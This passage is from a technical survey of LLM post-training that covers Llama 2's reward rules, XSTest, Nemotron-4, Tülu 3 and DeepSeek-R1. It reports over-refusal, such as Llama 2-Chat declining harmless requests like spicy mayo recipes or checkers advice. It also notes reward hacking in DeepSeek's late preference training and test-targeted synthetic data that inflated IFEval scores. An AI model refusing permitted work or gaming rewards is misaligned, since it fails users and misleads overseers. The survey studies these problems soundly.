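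The table applies the rule to two prompts, leaving out the whitening and the penalty. In the safe prompt, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. In the unsafe prompt, the user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. The scores for the first three responses are from the Llama 2 paper, and the scores for the last response are invented for illustration.

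| Prompt | Response | *R_s* | *R_h* | *R_c* | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, not tagged | Plays along | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| Pizza, not tagged | Declines as inappropriate | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −3.2 |
| Cars, tagged | Refuses | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Cars, tagged | Explains how | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.2 |

The helpfulness model determines the reward for the pizza prompt and the safety model determines it for the car prompt, so the policy learns to answer the first and refuse the second.

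The rule relies heavily on the tags. If Meta had failed to tag the car prompt, the threshold would still have caught the harmful answer and kept its score at 0.10. But the refusal would have received its helpfulness score of 0.20, reducing its lead in log-odds from 5.1 to 0.8. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones. It would have missed the Ponzi scheme explanation, which had a safety score of 0.21 and would have received 0.98 on an untagged prompt.

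Wrongly tagging a harmless prompt causes the opposite problem, because helpfulness then doesn't count towards the reward. The Llama 2 paper includes another reply to the pizza prompt that plays along enthusiastically and scores 0.81 for helpfulness but only 0.44 for safety, perhaps because it calls pineapple on pizza an abomination. If the prompt had been tagged, the refusal would have received a higher reward than this reply, because it scored 0.70 for safety. Wrong tags could therefore teach a policy to refuse harmless requests, although Meta doesn't report how often prompts were wrongly tagged.

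The rule also creates a jump in reward. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.98 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.98 if its safety score is 0.16. Above the threshold, a safer response to an untagged prompt gets no extra reward. Multiplying the two scores, as OpenAI did in 2025 for its safe-completion training, avoids both problems.

### Raising the amount of safety data

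Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affects the balance between helpfulness and safety. It trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most a tenth of the total. It then scored the models' responses with its two reward models.

Average safety scores rose substantially with more safety data, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness scores stayed the same, and Touvron and colleagues suggest this was because the model already had enough helpfulness data. They present the experiment as part of RLHF, but they produced each model by fine-tuning a pretrained model for two epochs with the SFT procedure. The experiment therefore tests the mix of fine-tuning data, not PPO or the threshold rule.

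False refusals increased as Meta added safety data. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, they rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, they rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57. The added data can't be the only cause, because the rate was already 15% before it was added.

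These refusals would hardly have changed the average helpfulness score. One refusal was 0.006% of the helpfulness set, which implies about 16,000 prompts. Even if each of the eight refusals had scored 0.9 lower than a normal answer, the average would have fallen by only 0.00045. Single examples show the change more clearly. When a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model trained with 1% of the safety data wrote insults that scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data declined, and its response scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. That model also refused the pizza invitation.

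*llama we doing this again*, a post on LessWrong, called a rate as low as 0.05% absurd, and a reader replied that the figure applied only to the helpfulness prompts. Both figures are useful. The lower one estimates how often the model wrongly refuses ordinary requests, and the higher one estimates how well it handles requests that contain alarming words.

Meta found a similar trade-off when it used context distillation to train the model to answer as if it had been given a safety instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". This led to more false refusals on ordinary prompts, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. Some answers to those prompts still became vague, so Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

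### XSTest

Users soon noticed the refusals, which extended to requests as innocent as how to make spicy mayo, according to Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*.

To measure the problem systematically, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe for *XSTest*. The safe prompts fall into ten categories, including figures of speech ("kill time"), safe contexts such as video games, and historical events. They read every response themselves and counted it as a partial refusal if the model refused but also gave some answer.

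| Refusals (%), full + partial | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

GPT-4 fully refused as many unsafe prompts as Llama 2-Chat did without a system prompt, but far fewer safe ones. So, at least on these prompts, Llama 2-Chat's false refusals weren't necessary for its safety. But the prompts are deliberately difficult, and some are unlikely in ordinary use, such as a question about why white grapes shouldn't have children, so the percentages don't measure how often a typical user would meet a refusal.

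The system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, told the model to avoid harmful, unethical and dangerous content, among other things. Removing it halved the share of safe prompts that the model refused fully or partly, from 59.6% to 29.6%, which supports Lambert's later view that deployment settings were partly to blame. Meta then dropped the system prompt as the default, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to their early results and other criticism. Training was also responsible for a good part of the problem, since the model without the system prompt still fully refused 60% of the questions set in safe contexts. It would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft, but not how to beat a partner at checkers, on the grounds that "beating someone" is inappropriate.

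Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusal of safe prompts to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of its meaning in the sentence. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests in Meta's safety data, the model would have had few examples from which to learn the harmless uses. They couldn't check this because Meta had not published the data. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since the 70B Llama model refused far more safe prompts than the 7B Mistral model.

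*FalseReject* (2025) criticises the common practice of detecting refusals by searching responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It separates direct refusals from answers that engage with a request but leave out anything harmful. Phrase matching in the earlier XSTest had counted GPT-4's advice on burying a hamster as a refusal because it began by offering sympathy. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends testing to longer conversations, including a language lesson in which the model follows several instructions and then refuses another harmless one.

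## Nemotron-4 340B and Tülu 3: synthetic data in the supervised and preference stages

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta had moved its annotation budget from written responses to comparisons. In 2024 two projects used models to generate most of both kinds of data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a 340-billion-parameter assistant whose SFT and preference data were over 98% synthetic. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, code and settings for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters built on Llama 3.1. Anthropic had used AI-written revisions in 2022 to make responses harmless, but these projects used synthetic data for nearly every skill.

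### From a topic to a preference pair

NVIDIA generated prompts with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model. Mixtral listed broad topics and then subtopics, which came to about 3,000 with some hand-picked ones. It then wrote questions about them. These were usually very short, such as "What is machine learning?", so Mixtral rewrote them to be more detailed. Other prompts asked for essays, asked questions about a web document, or posed maths and Python problems based on one of 29,000 keywords. NVIDIA also included real users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

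NVIDIA divided the prompts between SFT and preference training, with no overlap. For each SFT prompt, a model alternated between answering and writing the user's follow-up until the conversation had three turns. NVIDIA gave the simulated user a personality and deleted polite phrases such as "Thank you" to make the questions more realistic. It then scored the dialogues with the reward model and discarded those below a threshold.

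If NVIDIA used the question for preference training, several intermediate versions of the assistant answered it. A program can't check an explanation of machine learning, so the reward model ranked the answers, and NVIDIA paired a better one with a worse one. For maths problems with known solutions, or instructions a program could check, such as "answer in three paragraphs", NVIDIA could pair a correct response with an incorrect one without the reward model.

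In early rounds, a general language model chose the better of two responses. NVIDIA ran each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and kept only consistent choices. It later switched to the reward model. On the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the general model 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

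### HelpSteer2

People supplied about 20,000 examples, half of them for SFT. The other half was HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA used to train its reward model. It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations. Models wrote 94% of the responses, so people mainly contributed the ratings.

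At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.71 after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable annotators. It reached 0.79 after the team dropped responses on which raters still differed widely, though this last gain came partly from removing difficult cases. The dataset excludes about half of all ratings.

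The care taken with HelpSteer2 seems to have produced a better reward model. A 70B reward model trained on it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has about 15 times as many comparisons.

NVIDIA's reward model predicts the five ratings and combines them in a weighted sum. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a predicted rating has a fixed scale, so a single threshold can filter dialogues about different subjects. Predicting verbosity separately also helps the model distinguish length from helpfulness.

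Nemotron-4's reward model used the same 340B base as the policy, for a size ratio of 1. It scored 92.0% on RewardBench, 3.2 points more than a 70B reward model trained on the same data. The two base models came from different companies and differed in more than size, so the gain may not come from size alone. A large reward model was easier to run here than in PPO because it scored the data before training began and didn't have to share memory with the policy.

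### Two SFT stages, then DPO and RPO

NVIDIA found that training on every skill at once created conflicts, especially between coding and other tasks. It therefore began SFT with about 800,000 synthetic coding examples, followed by 200,000 examples of general tasks. The second set included 2% of the coding examples to limit forgetting.

Preference training started with DPO on 160,000 pairs. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and NVIDIA saw the probabilities of both fall as the gap widened, even when the preferred response was good. So it added a small SFT loss on the preferred response and kept only pairs whose preferred response was of high quality.

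DPO also ignores how much better one response is than the other. NVIDIA's alternative, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), trains the policy to match the gap between the reward model's scores. With *a* for the gap implied by the policy, β[log ρ(y_w) − log ρ(y_l)], and *b* for the gap in reward, the corresponding preferences are *p* = σ(*a*) and *q* = σ(*b*), and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = q\,\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

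This is zero when *a* equals *b*. The target for the implied preference under RPO is 55% if the preferred response scores 0.2 higher, and 88% if it scores 2 higher. DPO pushes the implied preference towards 100% in both cases, which can teach the policy to avoid a response that was nearly as good as the preferred one.

NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, each starting from the previous round's model.

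| | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| HumanEval, coding (%) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, school maths (%) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions (%) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The first round of RPO brought most of the improvement. It also used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, with looser filtering, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the new loss.

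In a human evaluation on 136 prompts, the final model beat a version of GPT-4 in 28% of comparisons and lost in 25%. On safety it was about level with Meta's Llama 3 70B, although it answered some requests such as "Write me a virus". NVIDIA had removed real prompts flagged as unsafe from the SFT data but kept them in the preference data so the model could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

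### A weaker model as the first teacher

NVIDIA started with data generated by Mixtral, a weaker model than the one it wanted to build. It used this data to train an early checkpoint of the 340B model, which was still in pretraining. The resulting model outperformed Mixtral and generated better data for a later checkpoint, and NVIDIA repeated the process.

A student model can surpass its teacher in this way because SFT doesn't have to supply all its knowledge. The 340B base model had already learned more from pretraining than Mixtral's base model had, so Mixtral's dialogues mainly had to show it how an assistant responds. The reward model also filtered out some of Mixtral's worst dialogues. NVIDIA attributes the progress to both better base models and better data, but gives no figures for how much each contributed.

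### The Tülu 3 SFT mixture

*Tülu 3* used stronger teachers, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lambert and colleagues kept existing responses written by people or leading models and used GPT-4o to write most of the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to new Python problems.

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) divides instruction data into three types: organic (written by people), converted (adapted from existing datasets) and synthetic. The Tülu 3 mixture contains all three types.

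| Skill | SFT prompts | Share | Examples of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | 36% | problems written by GPT-4o |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | synthetic programming tasks |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat (real users' conversations with GPT-4) |
| Safety | 110,983 | 12% | harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN (converted language tasks) |
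| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% | Aya |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% | prompts written by GPT-4o |

Models asked for thousands of prompts tend to repeat themselves, so the team had GPT-4o write each new prompt from the point of view of a different persona, such as a machine learning researcher, from a list of about 250,000.

They then retrained the 8B model with parts of the mixture missing. IFEval covers 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. IFEval-OOD, which the team wrote and didn't consult during development, covers 52 other types.

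| SFT data | Average of 12 tests | Safety | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| No safety data | 58.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| No WildChat | 58.9 | 95.2 | 70.1 | 20.8 | 7.5 | 75.8 |
| No persona data | 58.6 | 93.9 | 53.6 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 76.8 |
| No maths data | 58.2 | 93.5 | 70.6 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 64.1 |

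Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points. The average on the other 11 tests also fell, from 57.1 to 56.5, so there is no sign of an alignment tax from this part of the mixture. The safety score counts false refusals as errors, and Lambert and colleagues found that the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones helped to prevent them.

The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points, but GPT-4o had written it around the same 25 types of instruction that IFEval tests. On the 52 new types, the model did no better with the data than without it. Synthetic data makes it easy to produce 30,000 examples of what a test measures, and the score can then overstate the model's general skill.

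Differences of a point or two in the average are probably real for the 8B model, since five runs with different random seeds all averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. Three 70B runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so differences of that size could be noise for the 70B model. The SFT learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the two larger models. All three were trained for two epochs.

### On-policy pairs and length-normalised DPO

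For each preference prompt, four models wrote responses and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. They also made 19,444 pairs in which the Tülu 3 SFT model wrote one of the responses. Including such on-policy pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses. But DPO's pairs are fixed, so they are on-policy only at the start of training.

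Adding new prompts helped more than adding new pairs for existing prompts. Enlarging one dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts made almost no difference on average. The choice of judge also hardly mattered, as policies trained with five different language models as judges averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. The final mixes had about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B model.

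Lambert and colleagues used a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\rho(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\rho(y_l)\right)$$

A long response therefore can't create a large gap just by having more tokens. The team set β to 5, whereas the usual value is 0.1, but dividing by the number of tokens gives a multiplier of 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token response.

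The settings mattered as much as the algorithm. An early 8B checkpoint averaged 55.7. One epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 5 raised its average to 57.3, but three epochs with the same settings lowered it to 53.4, and three epochs with a β of 2 lowered it to 46.8. The best learning rate also depended on the data. On one mix of pairs, a 70B model scored 72.7 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷, while on the final mix it scored 71.1 at the higher rate and 74.4 at the lower. A developer who compares two datasets at a single learning rate could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

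The team also trained a reward model on the same kind of pairs and ran PPO against it. PPO came close to DPO's average but took 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one, or 14 times as much computing. They didn't tune the reward model, so the comparison is better evidence about the methods' computing needs than about which method is better.

### RLVR and the 405B model

The last stage of Tülu 3 was RLVR with PPO. A program gave a reward of 10 for answering a maths problem correctly or following an instruction, and 0 otherwise. On the 8B model, this raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 42.0 to 43.7. The 70B model's GSM8K score stayed at 93.5.

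None of this reward came from a learned reward model. When the team added a reward model's scores to the program's, the results became noisier and GSM8K accuracy improved less. The reward model was still useful for initializing PPO's value function, which worked better than initializing it from the DPO model. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT. Yuan and colleagues later saw this initialization fail, but their finding is compatible with Tülu 3's because Tülu 3's responses had at most 2,048 tokens and involved no long reasoning.

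Lower values of β let the policy drift further, and its average score across all tests usually fell as it drifted, even though a program checked the answers. The reward covered only maths and instruction following, so it did not penalise losses in other skills. The final 8B run used a β of 0.05. For the 70B run, *Tülu 3* gives 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. The 70B policy barely changed, with a KL divergence below 1 throughout, which the team attributed to its low learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷.

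For the 405B model, the team used a value function of only 8 billion parameters to save computing. By the memory arithmetic used for InstructGPT, the policy, reference model and value function would take up

$$16 \times (405 + 8) + 2 \times 405 = 7{,}418 \text{ GB}$$

compared with 13,770 GB if the value function were as large as the policy. The team dropped the GSM8K problems because the model had nearly mastered them, and the instruction data because it had helped little in early runs. That left only the MATH problems. DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and 75 steps of RLVR raised it to 67.3, with no sign of levelling off when the computing budget ran out.

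The 8B model's safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The largest drop was on prompts that tell the model to ignore its rules, where the score fell from 88.3 to 62.0. Harmlessness wasn't among the four qualities that GPT-4o rated, so a response that followed a harmful instruction well could have earned a high mark. The score on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that look dangerous, rose from 90.4 to 93.3. The 405B model's overall safety score fell by only one point.

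### What a teacher passes on

A model trained on another model's responses can learn that model's mistakes. GPT-4o wrote both the persona maths problems and their solutions, so there were no published answers to check them against. NVIDIA's filter is a reward model, which can't detect a false statement that its own base model also gets wrong. Lambert and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores fell as they added SFT data. Inherited errors might explain the fall, although DPO more than reversed it.

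Models also pick up habits of style from their training data. Tülu 3 models often wrote their working in LaTeX, a typesetting language, on a maths test that didn't call for it, which interfered with both the reasoning and the marking. The team had focused on MATH problems, which usually require LaTeX. Wordiness was less of a problem for Nemotron-4. NVIDIA's annotators found 20% of its responses too long, compared with 26% of GPT-4's.

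Refusals can also come from the teacher. When trained without any safety data, the Tülu 3 SFT model still scored 74.7 on safety, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant, probably because the remaining data included GPT-4's refusals. Some statements about a teacher's limits or identity would be false for the student, so the Tülu 3 team deleted responses that mentioned specific models or their developers. NVIDIA instead generated its own examples of declining tasks that its model couldn't do, such as those requiring internet access.

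According to Wang and colleagues, many providers forbid the use of their models' output to develop competing models. NVIDIA therefore chose Mixtral, which has a permissive licence, and removed ChatGPT's answers from the ShareGPT conversations while keeping the users' prompts. The Tülu 3 team rejected ShareGPT altogether because its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, and left HelpSteer2 out of the final data for the same reason. Yet Tülu 3 relies heavily on GPT-4o, so a company reusing the Tülu 3 data would still have to consider OpenAI's terms.

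### Human and synthetic data compared

In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are still needed to write prompts. They took about 454,000 prompts that real users had written, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had Llama 3.1 405B answer them. They compared this dataset with Magpie, in which a model wrote both the prompts and the responses. They fine-tuned four base models on each dataset and had GPT-4 score the models' MT-Bench answers out of 10.

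| Base model | Human-written prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.79 | 6.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.10 | 5.61 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.49 | 6.85 |

Human prompts gave better results on three of the four models. On OLMo 2 they gave worse results overall but better ones on the first turn of each conversation, probably because this version of Magpie contains multi-turn dialogues and the human set doesn't. The Magpie responses also came from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B. When the teacher and the number of examples were matched, human prompts still scored higher on Llama 3.1 8B, by 6.20 to 5.61 with one teacher and 6.50 to 5.82 with another. The team had picked the best-scoring examples from their larger pool for these tests, which may account for part of the lead.

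The quality of the responses mattered even more. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the responses already in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from 2023 models, it scored about 4.1 instead of 6.82. The results support using human prompts with answers from a strong model, but they don't show how human answers would compare, because Ma and colleagues didn't test any.

Results from both 2024 projects suggest that synthetic prompts don't fully replace real ones. NVIDIA's reward model rated Mixtral's responses as more helpful on synthetic prompts than on real ones, which suggests that the synthetic prompts were easier. Removing real users' conversations from Tülu 3's training data cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5.

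*Tülu 3* has the closest comparison of synthetic and human preference data. The team took the prompts from HelpSteer2, generated new responses and had GPT-4o rate them. DPO on this version gave better results than DPO on the human-rated original. However, the new responses came from newer models, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4o's ratings were better than people's. NVIDIA's pipeline also depended on human judgement more than its 98% figure suggests, because the reward model that ranked hundreds of thousands of synthetic pairs was trained on 10,000 human-rated ones.

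Open pipelines in 2026 continue to mix data sources. Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters (13 billion active), combines public instruction data, human-written prompts and synthetic instructions from stronger teacher models (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). Much of its coding data records an AI agent editing files, calling tools and running tests, so the model learns the process as well as the finished program. Its reinforcement learning stage uses a learned reward model only for prompts that have no objective check. Rufus-Air's SFT mixture comes entirely from public datasets.

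Developers who fine-tune an existing assistant can also use synthetic data to stop it from forgetting what it could already do. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes trials on a 4B model whose IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 after training on new tasks. Mixing in synthetic examples of general skills raised the IFEval score to 88.2 but didn't restore the maths score. Other settings changed between runs, so the figures are only indicative. For the final 120B model, the team added some of the base model's original training data and instruction-following examples in the model's own words, after which it followed instructions better than before.

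Data for reinforcement learning is harder to find. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the training of Marin Snowball, a fully open model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Feuer reports that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public and that other young laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers.

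## DeepSeek-R1: alternating supervised and reinforcement stages

Tülu 3 ended with a short run of RLVR, but DeepSeek made RLVR the main part of training for R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active), and alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a shorter account in *Nature* in September 2025, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

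### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the base model, without SFT. The team suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, partly because written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts behind them. A program gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

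The run was far longer than earlier RLHF runs. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, compared with 256,000 responses for InstructGPT. The KL coefficient was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement without limiting its eventual distance from V3-Base.

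R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. Its responses grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. It learned this without any SFT, but V3-Base's pretraining text already contained many worked solutions in maths and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models.

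But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its closing summary gave only the final answer. The model was also weak at writing and general questions, which its rewards didn't cover. DeepSeek brought SFT back to fix these faults.

### The four stages of R1

The first stage, called the cold start, was SFT on a few thousand examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek kept correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style mainly because users find such reasoning more engaging, though it acknowledged that the style could also make them trust the model too much. R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for the whole project after pretraining.

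The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Excluding the format reward, a correct answer with 70% of its reasoning in the target language would receive 1.7, and a wrong answer with all of its reasoning in that language would receive 1.0. In a trial on a 7B model, this reward stopped the drift into mixed languages and left maths scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek also set the clipping limit to 10, so clipping took effect only once a token had become 11 times as likely. It found that a lower limit could discard the gradients of too many tokens.

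For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 came from rejection sampling, in which the second-stage model wrote several responses to each prompt and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. For prompts with no rule-based check, DeepSeek-V3 acted as a generative reward model and compared the response with a reference answer. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many came from V3's own SFT data. General examples made up 22% of the set but only 6% of its tokens, because they averaged 1,420 tokens, compared with 6,094 for the maths examples.

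This stage restarted from V3-Base, so R1 was not built on the second stage's weights. Only the selected responses carried over, so the first round of reinforcement learning served to produce SFT data. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of transfer between stages "consolidation".

The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Programs still checked the answers to reasoning problems, and two reward models scored the responses to general prompts.

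| | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 preference pairs | 106,000 prompts, with responses marked safe or unsafe |
| Training method | compares two responses | classifies each response separately |
| Part of the response it scores | final summary only | reasoning and summary |

DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The helpfulness reward model scored only the summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content can appear in either.

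The helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1 plus a layer that outputs a score, so their size ratio was 1. DeepSeek's system loaded the reward model into GPU memory to score a batch of responses, then moved it out before updating the policy.

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety set, which determined which model scored the response. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta also let a very low safety score override the helpfulness score. DeepSeek describes no such override, so a harmful answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set could still have earned a high reward. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, before adding a separate risk-control system.

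### Why the preference reward came last

DeepSeek used general prompts and the two reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The published evidence is a training run in which the helpfulness model's reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell.

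This shows that the policy got worse at coding, but it doesn't show whether its general answers also got worse. An alignment tax could produce the same pattern, and only independent ratings of the general answers would distinguish the two explanations. GRPO may also have contributed, because a high score for the summary reinforces the reasoning before it, which the helpfulness model did not evaluate.

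At 512 responses per step, 400 steps produce about 205,000 responses, some of them to reasoning problems. That is close to the number in InstructGPT's entire PPO run, so the preference training was short only compared with the rest of R1's training. Anthropic had kept its reward model up to date by retraining it every week. DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models for reasoning partly because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates training. NVIDIA later reversed the order in Nemotron-Cascade, running RLHF before the other reinforcement learning stages.

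### Results after each stage

Guo and colleagues tested R1-Zero and the model produced by each of R1's stages.

| | R1-Zero | Cold-start SFT | Reasoning RL | 800,000-example SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
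| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult chat (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The cold start raised the IFEval score by 25 points but left AIME accuracy 19 points below R1-Zero's, a drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reasoning RL recovered most of that loss but improved chat performance little. The third-stage model then scored higher on AIME than the model that had generated its reasoning data, although it had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Filtering probably helped, because the third-stage model learned only from correct responses. Even the final R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond.

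The biggest gains in the last stage were in chat. DeepSeek published no scores from just before the final 400 steps, so we can't tell how much the reward models contributed. The Arena-Hard gain may also overstate the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model learned a standard close to the one used in the test.

### When a better SFT score is misleading

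The final model was strong even though AIME accuracy dropped after the cold start. However, DeepSeek didn't run the later stages without the cold start, so we can't tell from R1 whether a different SFT checkpoint would have led to a better or worse final model.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's score after SFT predicts its score after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and scored them on seven maths benchmarks before and after GRPO. For Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

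Repeating the same examples was one cause. Mistral NeMo 12B's SFT score kept improving for up to four epochs, but its post-GRPO score levelled off after two. Qwen3 4B's final score fell with more SFT, even though its SFT score was well above the base model's. Training on the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly but left less room for later improvement. Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after GRPO. OpenAI likewise started InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from models trained for two epochs rather than from its 16-epoch SFT baselines.

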